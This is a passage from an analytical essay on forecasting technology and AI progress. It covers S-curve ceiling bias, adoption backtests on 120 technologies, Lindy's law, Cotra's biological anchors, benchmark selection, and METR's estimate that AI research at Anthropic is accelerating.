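| Straight-line method | 0.4 | 0.20 to 0.55 |
| Non-linear least squares | 0.7 | 0.2 to 20 |

Both medians are too low. The inflection point was ten years away, but the straight-line method typically put it seven years away. Its forecasts followed the true curve until the technology reached about 20% of its ceiling, then fell below it. The fitted ceilings stayed too low until 30% to 40% of the curve was visible. Both methods estimated the growth rate about right, so a typical analyst would have known how fast the technology was growing but expected it to slow down too soon. More measurements over the same early stretch make the estimates less scattered but can't replace data from further up the curve.

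Wagenvoort offers this as a statistical reason for Amara's law, the saying that people overestimate a technology's effects in the short run and underestimate them in the long run. It could explain why forecasters predicted plateaus too early, even if they weren't timid, but only when they had fitted an S-curve. Farmer and Lafond's cost extrapolations, which had no ceiling, showed no significant bias for a decade. Estimating a ceiling from early data can create a bias that simple extrapolation doesn't have.

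However, the bias is in the typical fit and not always in the average. With least squares, a quarter of the fits put the ceiling at 20 or more times its true value, which made the mean far too high. How high depends partly on Wagenvoort's arbitrary choice to stop the search at 100 times the true ceiling. A single least-squares fit to early data, such as the Wharton team's, could therefore easily put the ceiling several times too low or many times too high.

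The low bias also appeared with two other kinds of noise and with the Gompertz curve, another S-curve that slows down earlier. But when the noise was five times as large, the bias could reverse.

Wagenvoort corrects the bias by simulating it. Even early data give roughly correct estimates of the growth rate and the amount of noise, so the procedure uses them to generate many artificial S-curves with a known ceiling. It cuts these curves off at various stages, fits each one, and records how far the fitted ceiling falls below the known one. It then picks the stage at which the artificial curves appear to be as far from their inflection point as the real technology does. If fitted ceilings at that stage average 0.4 times the true one, the procedure divides the real technology's fitted ceiling by 0.4, so 4,000 becomes 10,000.

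In simulations where the technology had reached 5% of its ceiling, the median corrected estimate of the ceiling was about right, and the middle half of the estimates ranged from 60% to 125% of the true value. With twice the noise and the technology at 5% of its ceiling or less, the median corrected estimate was 30% to 80% of the true value.

For solar power, the corrected curve reaches about 9,000 gigawatts of capacity by 2030, five times the 2024 level. The International Energy Agency's scenario for net-zero emissions needed about 6,700. But solar's estimated noise is about five times the level in the main simulations. The bias can reverse when noise is that high, so the correction may have moved the ceiling in the wrong direction. Wagenvoort presents the result as a demonstration of the method, not a definitive forecast.

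### Forecasts built from 120 completed curves

The thesis's second paper, written with Farmer, Lafond and Joel Dyer, uses historical data on the adoption of 120 technologies, ranging from monasteries in twelfth-century Europe to canals, dishwashers and phone subscriptions. The data measure how widely people used each technology, not how well it performed. For many of the technologies, the ceiling on adoption is partly known in advance. For example, no more than 100% of households can own a dishwasher.

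The team's approach was to let completed curves supply what early data can't. Its forecasts start from a *prior*, a range of plausible growth rates, noise levels and ceilings that reflects the historical cases, and then narrow that range using the technology's own data. The curve is a Bertalanffy–Richards curve, which biologists developed to describe the growth of animals:

*dY*/*dt* = *kY*[1 − (*Y*/*L*)<sup>*β*</sup>]

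Setting *β* to 1 gives the logistic curve. The team used 2/3 for every technology, so growth is fastest at 46% of the ceiling and the final approach to the ceiling is more gradual than in the logistic. The resulting curve explained 93% of the variation in the 120 histories. But the logistic fitted the finished histories almost as well, so a close fit in hindsight is little help in choosing a curve for forecasting.

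The team then tested forecasts made when each technology had reached 5%, 10%, 25% or 50% of its eventual ceiling. Only 68 technologies had enough early data for the 5% test.

| Share of ceiling reached | Typical error, in either direction | Median forecast compared with the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | factor of 2.5 | 7% too low |
| 10% | factor of 2.1 | 7% too high |
| 25% | factor of 1.8 | 12% too high |
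| 50% | factor of 1.4 | 35% too high |

According to the paper's abstract, forecasts from the 5% stage are typically accurate to within a factor of two, which is somewhat better than these results. The choice of curve also mattered a great deal. With a Gompertz curve, the median forecast from the 5% stage was about half the actual value.

The forecasts probably shift from slightly low to clearly high partly because of how the test picks its starting points. A technology at 5% of its eventual ceiling has up to twentyfold growth ahead of it, while one at 50% can at most double, but a forecaster at the time wouldn't know which case applied. Choosing starting points by the eventual ceiling selects on the outcome, which makes early forecasts look too pessimistic and late ones too optimistic. The first paper's result is harder to explain this way, because its fitted ceilings were too low at early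 stages but not clearly too high at later ones.

The team also checked *calibration*, or whether a 90% range contains the outcome nine times in ten. Too many technologies grew beyond the top of their original ranges, so the team stretched the ranges, mostly upward, by an amount fitted to the same 120 histories. Leaving out one technology at a time hardly changed this amount. After the stretching, fewer than 5% of technologies fell below their 90% range in early forecasts, so the lower limits are cautious.

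The team then applied the method to solar and wind power, which were not among the 120. The figures are in petawatt-hours (trillions of kilowatt-hours) of useful energy a year.

| | 2024 | Median forecast for 2050 | 90% range for 2050 | Estimated share of ceiling reached by 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar | 1.9 | about 80 | 13–470 | 2% (range 0.3–14%) |
| Wind | just over 2 | about 5 | 4–17 | 43% (range 12–63%) |

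Wagenvoort and colleagues compared the forecasts with 1,837 scenarios from the latest assessment by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The median solar forecast is about ten times the 7.7 petawatt-hours in a typical scenario for 2050 and higher than nearly all the scenarios. The median wind forecast is lower than many of the scenarios, including the typical one. A forecaster who used solar as the only reference case might have concluded that the scenarios were too cautious about both technologies, but the forecasts based on the full set of histories exceed the typical scenario only for solar.

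The two forecasts differ because wind's growth has begun to slow, while solar's is still almost indistinguishable from an exponential. The solar data therefore contain almost no information about solar's ceiling, and according to the thesis, the estimate of that ceiling comes from the prior. When the team let total energy demand grow by 2% a year, they used a lower prior for the ceiling, and the median solar forecast for 2050 fell from about 80 to about 60.

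The upper end of the solar range, 470 petawatt-hours, also looks implausible. It is almost six times the useful energy the world consumes today, which is roughly 80 petawatt-hours. The method uses only past growth, so it doesn't account for whether anyone would want that much energy by 2050.

### How the 120 technologies were chosen

Because the solar forecast depends so heavily on other technologies' ceilings, it matters which technologies the team kept. It began with 1,362 series and applied these requirements in turn:

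| Requirement | Series left | Different technologies left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,362 | 339 |
| At least ten observations | 958 | 290 |
| Growth to at least 80% of the fitted ceiling | 668 | 216 |
| At least five observations below 35% of the ceiling | 457 | 155 |
| One series per technology | 155 | 155 |
| A believable ceiling and usable data | 121 | 121 |
| No near-duplicates | 120 | 120 |

The 80% requirement let the team compare forecasts with known outcomes, but it excludes technologies that are still far from their ceilings. A fitted ceiling that is too low can make an unfinished technology look finished, so the team also removed series that passed the test but showed no visible bend, including satellite launches, high-speed rail and lithium-ion batteries. The collection therefore lacks the trends that a skeptic of plateaus would most want to include.

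The same requirement may exaggerate how much faster technologies now spread. The team found that newer technologies in the collection grew faster than older ones, but a slow technology introduced in 1990 might not have reached 80% of its ceiling yet, which would exclude it from the collection.

A technology that stalled early and disappeared within a few years is probably missing from the collection, as in the cost databases. If it stalled but stayed at that level, it can pass every test, because the fitted ceiling is the level where growth stopped. It then counts as having completed its growth, even if it reached only a tenth of what its backers had expected. The collection therefore can't show how often technologies fall short of their apparent potential.

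The team also cut off long declines, since an S-curve can't describe them. A program flagged declines in 306 series, and the team changed the program's cutoff in 85 of them after looking at the graphs. The series for the insecticide DDT ends in 1965, seven years before the United States banned most uses of it. Someone in 1960 who expected DDT production to stay near its ceiling through the 1980s would have been badly wrong, but the backtest ends too early to count that as an error.

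This collection includes nuclear power, which Farmer and Lafond dropped from their cost tests, as a mature technology. The series gives nuclear's share of the world's useful energy from 1965 to 2002, while gas and hydropower series from the same sources continue to 2023. The team most likely removed the roughly two decades after 2002, when nuclear's share declined. Measuring share rather than total use can also make growth seem to end early. The coal series stops in 1940, although the world now burns far more coal than it did then.

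The result also depends on what counts as one technology, as with incandescent bulbs and LEDs. The collection has separate series for steamships in the United Kingdom, ending in 1927, and for all the country's ships, ending in 1967. A forecaster who correctly predicted the end of growth in steamships could still have been forty years too early about shipping as a whole.

The team also removed data that reflected wars and financial crises, such as American bauxite production from 1942 to 1944. For cane sugar in Japan, it dropped the prewar years and treated the recovery from wartime shortages as the start of an S-curve. This is reasonable for studying undisturbed growth, but forecasters can't exclude future wars and crises, so their errors will probably be larger than those in the backtests.

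As a check, the team put back the 34 technologies it had removed for having doubtful ceilings or poor data, and got similar results. But all 34 had already passed the 80% requirement, so this check couldn't show the effect of leaving out unfinished growth. Wagenvoort acknowledges that the data favor successful technologies and that the results apply only to technologies that follow an S-curve.

These exclusions could bias the solar forecast in either direction. Leaving out technologies that are still growing probably makes typical ceilings look too low, while leaving out those that disappeared early makes them look too high. The checks don't show which effect is larger.

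### Lindy's law as a default

In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander recommends Lindy's law for anyone who treats AI as a complete mystery. He imagines walking past a geyser with a sign giving the time since its last eruption. If that was 100,000 years ago, an eruption in the next hour is very unlikely, because he would have to have arrived at the very end of a long wait. If it was ten minutes ago, an eruption within the hour is quite likely.

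The rule follows from assuming that the visitor arrives at a random moment. The fraction of the wait that has already passed is then equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. A process that has lasted *t* years will last more than *s* further years only if that fraction is below *t*/(*t* + *s*), so the chance of this is

*t* / (*t* + *s*)

Alexander dates the current era of AI progress from 2019, which made it seven years old when he wrote. Under the formula, it has a 7/9 chance of lasting more than two further years and a 22% chance of ending sooner. The median is another seven years. He also writes that a process continues "on average" for as long as it already has, but this is true only of the median. The mean is infinite, because the chance of lasting a given time falls so slowly as that time gets longer.

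Lindy's law is less favorable to continued progress than Alexander's use of it may suggest. It gives a seven-year-old trend a 42% chance of ending within five years. It is also very imprecise, with a 90% range for the remaining time of about four months to 133 years.

The result depends on when the trend began, and AI has several plausible starting dates:

| Start of the trend | Age in 2026 | Chance of ending within two years | Chance of ending within five years |
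|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, when time horizons began to grow faster | 2 years | 50% | 71% |
| 2019, the start Alexander uses | 7 years | 22% | 42% |
| 2000, the end of the second AI winter | 26 years | 7% | 16% |

One trend in AI can end while another continues. For example, growth in time horizons could return to its pre-2024 pace, which would end the faster trend since then but leave AI still improving quickly.

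The estimate also depends on whether a trend's age is measured in years or doublings. METR's time horizons doubled roughly fifteen times between 2019 and May 2026. If Lindy's law applies to doublings, the median estimate is that the trend will last another fifteen, which would take about four and a half years at the latest reported rate of one every 3.6 months. Alexander's version, which uses years, gives seven years, and the law provides no reason to prefer either unit.

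Applying Lindy's law to a particular trend also requires assuming that the trend's age doesn't indicate how close it is to ending. This assumption is false for people. Lindy's law would give a 90-year-old an even chance of living to 180, but anyone who knows how long people usually live can make a much better estimate. Similarly, a good record of how long technology trends last would be more useful than Lindy's law.

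The assumption that we observe at a random moment is harder to defend for AI than for a geyser, because people don't check on technology trends at random times. They start arguing about a trend when it has become long, steep or alarming, and the effect on the forecast depends on how far through its life the trend usually is by then. If people notice trends only in the last third of a trend's life, at a random moment within that third, a seven-year-old trend has a 67% chance of ending within two years. If they notice trends only in the first third, the chance is zero, because at least fourteen years remain.

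Airspeed attracted attention late in its growth. In 1965 the record had been rising quickly for twenty years, so Lindy's law would have given a median of twenty more, but nearly all the growth was already over. Solar power attracted attention earlier, when most of its growth was still to come.

Noticing trends because they have reached a certain age causes a different problem. If every trend has a 10% chance of ending each year, a seven-year-old trend has a 19% chance of ending within two years, close to the 22% from Lindy's law. But a thirty-year-old trend also has a 19% chance, while Lindy's law gives 6%. A writer who picks a trend because it has lasted thirty years, and then applies Lindy's law, would be far too confident that it will continue.

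Farmer and Lafond's hindcasts offer a rough test of Lindy's law. If their cost trends had been ten years old at each forecast and had ended as often as the law implies, the average technology would have lost about three of the next ten years' progress. That should have biased the forecasts within the first decade, but no bias appeared, perhaps because cost trends last longer than the law implies. However, many of the trends were probably older than their records, and a fifty-year-old trend would be expected to lose less than one year's progress over the next ten. The hindcasts could also have missed a loss of this size because they left out technologies without clear improvement.

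A better test would need the ages of all trends under way at some past date. Under Lindy's law, about half of them should have continued for at least as long as they had already lasted.

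## Whether past technologies can stand in for AI at all

Even a complete record of how long technology trends last could be a poor guide to AI. Solar modules got cheaper as manufacturers built more factories, and the airspeed record stopped rising after military funding moved from bombers to missiles. Neither cause affects how good language models will be in 2030. Some people would therefore set aside all past technologies, both the famous examples and the full databases, and forecast AI from its own drivers: computing power, algorithms, data, money and the research that AI itself does.

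A reference class is most useful to someone who knows nothing about a technology except its past. AI forecasters know much more, such as which data centers companies plan to build, and can use this knowledge to spot a limit before it shows up in the trend. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, the computing power used to train the largest models has grown about 3.6-fold a year, a rate that would multiply it by about 600 in five years. Cheaper chips and longer training runs would supply part of the increase, but forecasters can ask who would pay for the rest. Studying the cost history of a past technology such as polypropylene would not lead them to ask this.

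AI models also now do some of the research that leads to the next models. Most past technologies didn't contribute to their own improvement in this way. Better aluminum, for example, doesn't help anyone find a cheaper way to make aluminum. Computer chips are a partial exception, since engineers use computers to design them.

A forecast based on a list of drivers needs a number for each driver, and most of those numbers have to come from the past.

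### The biological anchors forecast

Ajeya Cotra, whose forecast of task lengths for 2026 soon looked too low, had made a much more ambitious forecast in 2020. It estimated when someone could afford to train artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as a person at nearly everything. She estimated how much computation this would take using five comparisons, mostly with biology, which gave the forecast its name, "biological anchors". One was with the computation that a human brain performs, and another was with all the computation in the brains of every animal in evolutionary history. She took a weighted average of the five.

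She then projected how fast developers would approach that amount. Developers can buy more computation by spending more or as chips get cheaper, and better algorithms get more ability out of the same computation. *Effective compute* combines these three effects. Her central date for AGI fell in the 2050s.

In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander reviewed the accuracy of Cotra's forecast, using a comparison that John Crox made in 2025 with data from the research group Epoch AI. Cotra had come close on spending and the price of computation, even though she made the forecast before the boom in data centers. But she had assumed that algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year, and Epoch AI's figure was about 200%. She and Tom Davidson, who updated her model in 2023, expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold, a difference that compounds to a factor of about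 230 over five years.

On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for roughly three-quarters of the gap. The rest comes from computing power, partly because Cotra hadn't allowed for developers training their models for longer.

When Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's version of the model, the forecast date for AGI moved from 2043 to 2030. Nobody can check that date yet, so the change doesn't show that the model is right. But modeling the drivers of AI progress has an advantage over an analogy with aircraft, because it gave Crox a specific faulty number to find and replace.

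### Where the 30% came from

Cotra wrote that she had done "very little research" on algorithmic progress and had spent less time on it than on any other main part of the model. She relied mainly on a 2020 paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who measured how much computation six image-recognition models from 2012 to 2019 each needed to match AlexNet, the leading model of 2012. The last one needed about 44 times less than AlexNet. She also cited their figures for software that solves mixed integer programs, a kind of optimization problem, and a colleague's summary of a 2013 survey by Katja Grace that covered six areas of computing.

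| Trend | Time to halve the computation needed | Yearly gain in efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Matching AlexNet, 2012–2019 | 16 months | 68% |
| Solving mixed integer programs, 1996–2017 | 13 months | 90% |
| Grace's six areas | 13 to 36 months | 26% to 90% |
| Cotra's assumption | about 32 months | 30% |
| Epoch AI's estimate for AI, 2020–2025 | about 8 months | 200% |

Cotra chose a slower rate than the AlexNet trend because she thought such trends would overstate progress toward AGI. Large groups of researchers had worked directly on those narrow, well-defined problems, whereas nobody could yet measure progress on AGI. Her argument was reasonable, but the adjustment made the forecast worse, although it explains only about a third of her error on algorithms. The other two-thirds would have remained if she had used the AlexNet trend unadjusted. Even the fastest precedent she considered was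 less than half as fast as the progress that followed.

Alexander explains this by arguing that algorithmic progress can differ tenfold in speed between easy and hard tasks. Researchers had already found most of the savings on the easy task of matching AlexNet, while many more remained at the frontier. If he is right, the way Cotra's precedent was selected helps explain why it was slow. Researchers can measure years of progress toward a fixed level of ability only if AI reached that level years ago, and by the time they measure it, that level is usually an easy one.

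Cotra therefore still had to choose a reference case when she modeled AI's drivers, but she chose it for one input rather than for AI as a whole, where fewer readers would notice it. The blogger Nostalgebraist did notice, and pointed out that the algorithmic forecast rested on a single paper about image classifiers. He mainly criticized her reliance on Moore's law, though, which turned out to matter much less.

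Yudkowsky's more basic objection was that he expected some new approach to AI to make the whole calculation irrelevant. Alexander judges that this hadn't happened by 2026, and that Cotra had therefore chosen the right drivers, even though she badly misestimated one of them.

### Which AI trends have a stable unit

Another option is to treat AI as one more technology and compare its record with those in the databases. As in the databases, the unit of measurement has to mean the same thing every year. Farmer and Lafond give electricity as a favorable example, because a kilowatt-hour is always the same amount of energy. But even for electricity, making power plants cleaner and safer raised the cost of a kilowatt-hour, and the unit doesn't measure those improvements.

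Most measures of AI are much worse. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that a step from 10% to 20% on a test may be a bigger or smaller improvement than a step from 80% to 90%. A student who gets six answers right out of ten isn't 50% better at mathematics than one who gets four. Test scores can usually rank models, but measuring a rate of progress also requires knowing how far apart they are.

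METR's task lengths look more promising because they are in minutes, a stable unit of time, but Nguyen and Fithian show that a minute isn't a stable unit of difficulty for AI. They found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard. They also estimated each model's general ability on METR's 228 tasks without converting it into time. After rescaling, those ability scores matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly, and more closely than the horizons from Nguyen and Fithian's own, better-fitting method did. METR's chart may therefore track ability on this particular set of tasks more than the length of task a model can handle.

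The human times are also approximate. About four engineers typically attempted each task, and METR averaged the times of those who succeeded. For 29% of the tasks, it had no usable timings and relied on an expert's estimate. The 228 tasks take people up to about 30 hours, and longer tasks may not get harder at the same rate. In other fields, human time may not work as a unit at all. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's finding that it poorly predicted whether AI could answer questions about videos.

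Nguyen and Fithian dispute what exponential growth in time horizons, measured in minutes, means, not whether it has happened. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4.9 hours and Claude Opus 4.6 had one of 12.0. Lewis points out that if ability is proportional to hours, that one step was a bigger advance than all previous AI progress. If each doubling is an equal advance, it was only about 1.3 doublings out of many. A doubling time of 3.6 months means the natural logarithm of the horizon rises by 2.3 a year, nearly three times as fast as the logarithm of DNA sequencing cost, the fastest-changing series in the database, has changed. But the sequencing series is in dollars, not minutes, so the comparison doesn't show that AI is improving three times as fast.

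The price of a fixed level of performance would be a closer match. A researcher could choose a test score and record the lowest price anyone pays to reach it each year. The series would be in dollars, like the price of a watt of solar capacity, but it would have some familiar problems. Companies may sell below cost to win customers, as Chinese solar manufacturers did. Developers can train a model for the test, so the price of the score may fall faster than the price of the ability it is meant to measure. Buyers also move on to better models, so the series may end up tracking an outdated product, like the Model T.

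The rate would also depend on the performance level the researcher picked. For example, Cotra relied on a trend in which the computational efficiency of matching a 2012 model rose 68% a year, while Epoch AI later estimated a rise of about 200% a year for AI near the frontier.

### Choosing a benchmark

A writer who uses only AI's own record still has to choose which tests to include. In April 2026, Epoch AI looked for acceleration on four measures. On three of them, reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as earlier models: METR's time horizons, an index of mathematics tests, and the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The fourth showed no acceleration. It was an index based on WeirdML V2, which gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. A writer could therefore support a claim of either steady progress or acceleration by choosing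 between WeirdML and mathematics, much as writers can choose between clock speed and transistor counts.

The three measures that sped up are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Checkable answers make it easy both to score a test and to train models by reinforcement learning. Skills with checkable answers are therefore more likely to be measured and also improve faster, which is selection on the outcome even if nobody intends it. For this reason, the three-to-one result doesn't mean that three-quarters of AI abilities have accelerated. The evidence from WeirdML is also limited, because Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models.

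Benchmarks are also subject to selection, much like the Performance Curve Database's requirement of ten unbroken years of data, because a benchmark that every model fails or every model passes shows no trend. Epoch AI said its analysis was limited mainly by a shortage of benchmarks that span enough model releases. Designers respond by writing tests that distinguish between the models available at the time. Lewis warns that this practice could produce the same artifact in several measures, so agreement between the Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's time horizons may be weaker confirmation than it seems.

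Adding harder tests helps only partly. Kinniment and colleagues describe AI's research abilities as "harder to measure" in the title of METR's November 2026 update. As Newsroom America explains, success in work such as choosing a research direction is ill-defined or slow to confirm, so progress is hard to train for and to track.

### A forecast range for algorithmic efficiency

Algorithmic efficiency can be measured in one of the more stable units available, the computation needed to reach a given level of ability. Epoch AI estimates that this computation fell to a third of its previous level each year between 2020 and 2025. If that is right, the drift is −1.10, the natural logarithm of one-third. The volatility has to be estimated from other technologies, because Epoch AI's estimate gives only an average rate, not yearly figures.

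Farmer and Lafond's straight line gives a volatility of

0.02 + 0.76 × 1.10 = 0.86

Their random-walk model, with five yearly changes and a carryover of 0.63, converts this into a standard deviation in logarithms of 1.7 for a two-year forecast and 3.5 for a five-year one. Their fit on logarithmic scales gives a volatility of only 0.54. The table shows how many times more efficient algorithms would become under each version.

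| Years ahead from 2025 | Median gain | 90% range, straight line | 90% range, logarithmic fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9-fold | 0.6 to 150 | 1.5 to 53 |
| 5 | 243-fold | 0.8 to 71,000 | 7 to 8,900 |

The straight-line fit gives a five-year range from a slight decline to a 71,000-fold gain, which is nearly useless for planning. The other fit, to the same 53 technologies, gives a range whose top is one-eighth as high. Both fits extrapolate beyond their data here, since even DNA sequencing had a drift of only −0.84. Using the volatility of solar modules, 0.15, would give a five-year range of 90-fold to 660-fold. The width of the forecast therefore depends mostly on which past technologies are used to estimate volatility.

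AI also differs from the products in the database because developers don't forget an efficient algorithm once they have it, whereas a product's cost can rise when oil or labor gets more expensive. The widest range extends below a gain of 1, which makes little sense for AI, so a better model would cut off that end of the range.

The calculation also assumes that algorithmic efficiency follows the same kind of random walk as the costs of milk and transistors, and that the rate measured over five years will last. The tripling is an estimate, and if Alexander is right about easy and hard tasks, it would differ at another level of ability.

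Wide ranges can still be useful inside a model of causes. The AlexNet trend had a drift of −0.52. Extending it five years from 2020 by the same method, with the straight-line volatility, gives a median gain of 13-fold and a 90% range from no gain to about 180-fold. If efficiency tripled every year, the gain was 243-fold, which is not far above that range. Cotra's fixed 30% implied a gain of less than fourfold. The comparison is loose because the two trends concern different levels of ability, but it supports AI researcher Marius Hobbhahn's criticism that her model was overconfident because it used single values instead of ranges for quantities such as algorithmic efficiency. Her published range gave less than a 10% chance of AGI arriving as early as many forecasters now expect.

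### When the pace changes

All of these ranges start from an average of past years, so they can be badly wrong if the rate changes. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is evidence that it has. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main figures. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as in the preceding year and a half, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

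A rough calculation of how this would change the forecast of algorithmic efficiency assumes that the index rises linearly with the logarithm of effective compute, that computing power keeps growing 3.6-fold a year, and that better algorithms supply all of the extra progress. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the speed-up.

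| Overall pace compared with before | Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Gain over two years |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 3-fold | 9-fold |
| 1.4 times as fast | 8-fold | 59-fold |
| 1.9 times as fast | 25-fold | 630-fold |

If the faster pace lasted two years, the gain would be about 70 times the extrapolated median and four times the top of the widest 90% range. The exact figures are not very reliable, because Epoch AI's estimates start in 2020 and METR's comparison period starts in 2024. But even the middle row falls outside the narrower range.

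The middle row shows METR's result for models from all developers instead of only Anthropic's. METR suggested that the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. The choice of models also matters. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could see a single jump with little change of pace before or after it. Adding recent internal models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9, but outsiders can't repeat that analysis.

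Farmer and Lafond found that longer histories made better forecasts, but relying on a long history fails after a lasting change of pace, because most of the data then describe the old rate. A forecaster who uses only the latest year avoids this problem but may mistake a temporary burst for a lasting change. It isn't possible to tell from the database which of the two is happening at Anthropic.

A model of what causes AI progress is more likely to work than a comparison with past technologies. METR tentatively estimated that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked out how much help that would require. Algorithms are only one source of progress, so doubling the overall pace through algorithms alone means improving them perhaps two to three times as fast. Researchers also need computing power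 to test their ideas. If labor and experiments matter equally, the speed-up in labor has to be the square of the speed-up in algorithms, or four to nine times. She raised this to about ten times because researchers find the easiest ideas first. Anthropic's staff informally reported a speed-up of about twelve times.

Her result is sensitive to the assumption that labor and experiments matter equally. If labor counted for only a third, the required speed-up would be two to three cubed, or 8 to 27 times, even if ideas got no harder to find. The staff's reports are consistent with either weighting.

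People who study these drivers closely were also surprised. According to Mowshowitz, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. He may still prove nearly right, since METR's range starts at 1.3, but METR's central estimate is well above his.

Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Whether it compounds depends on how fast AI's help grows relative to the difficulty of finding new ideas. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. But to estimate how quickly ideas will get harder to find, a forecaster has to look at past research and choose which fields and years to count.
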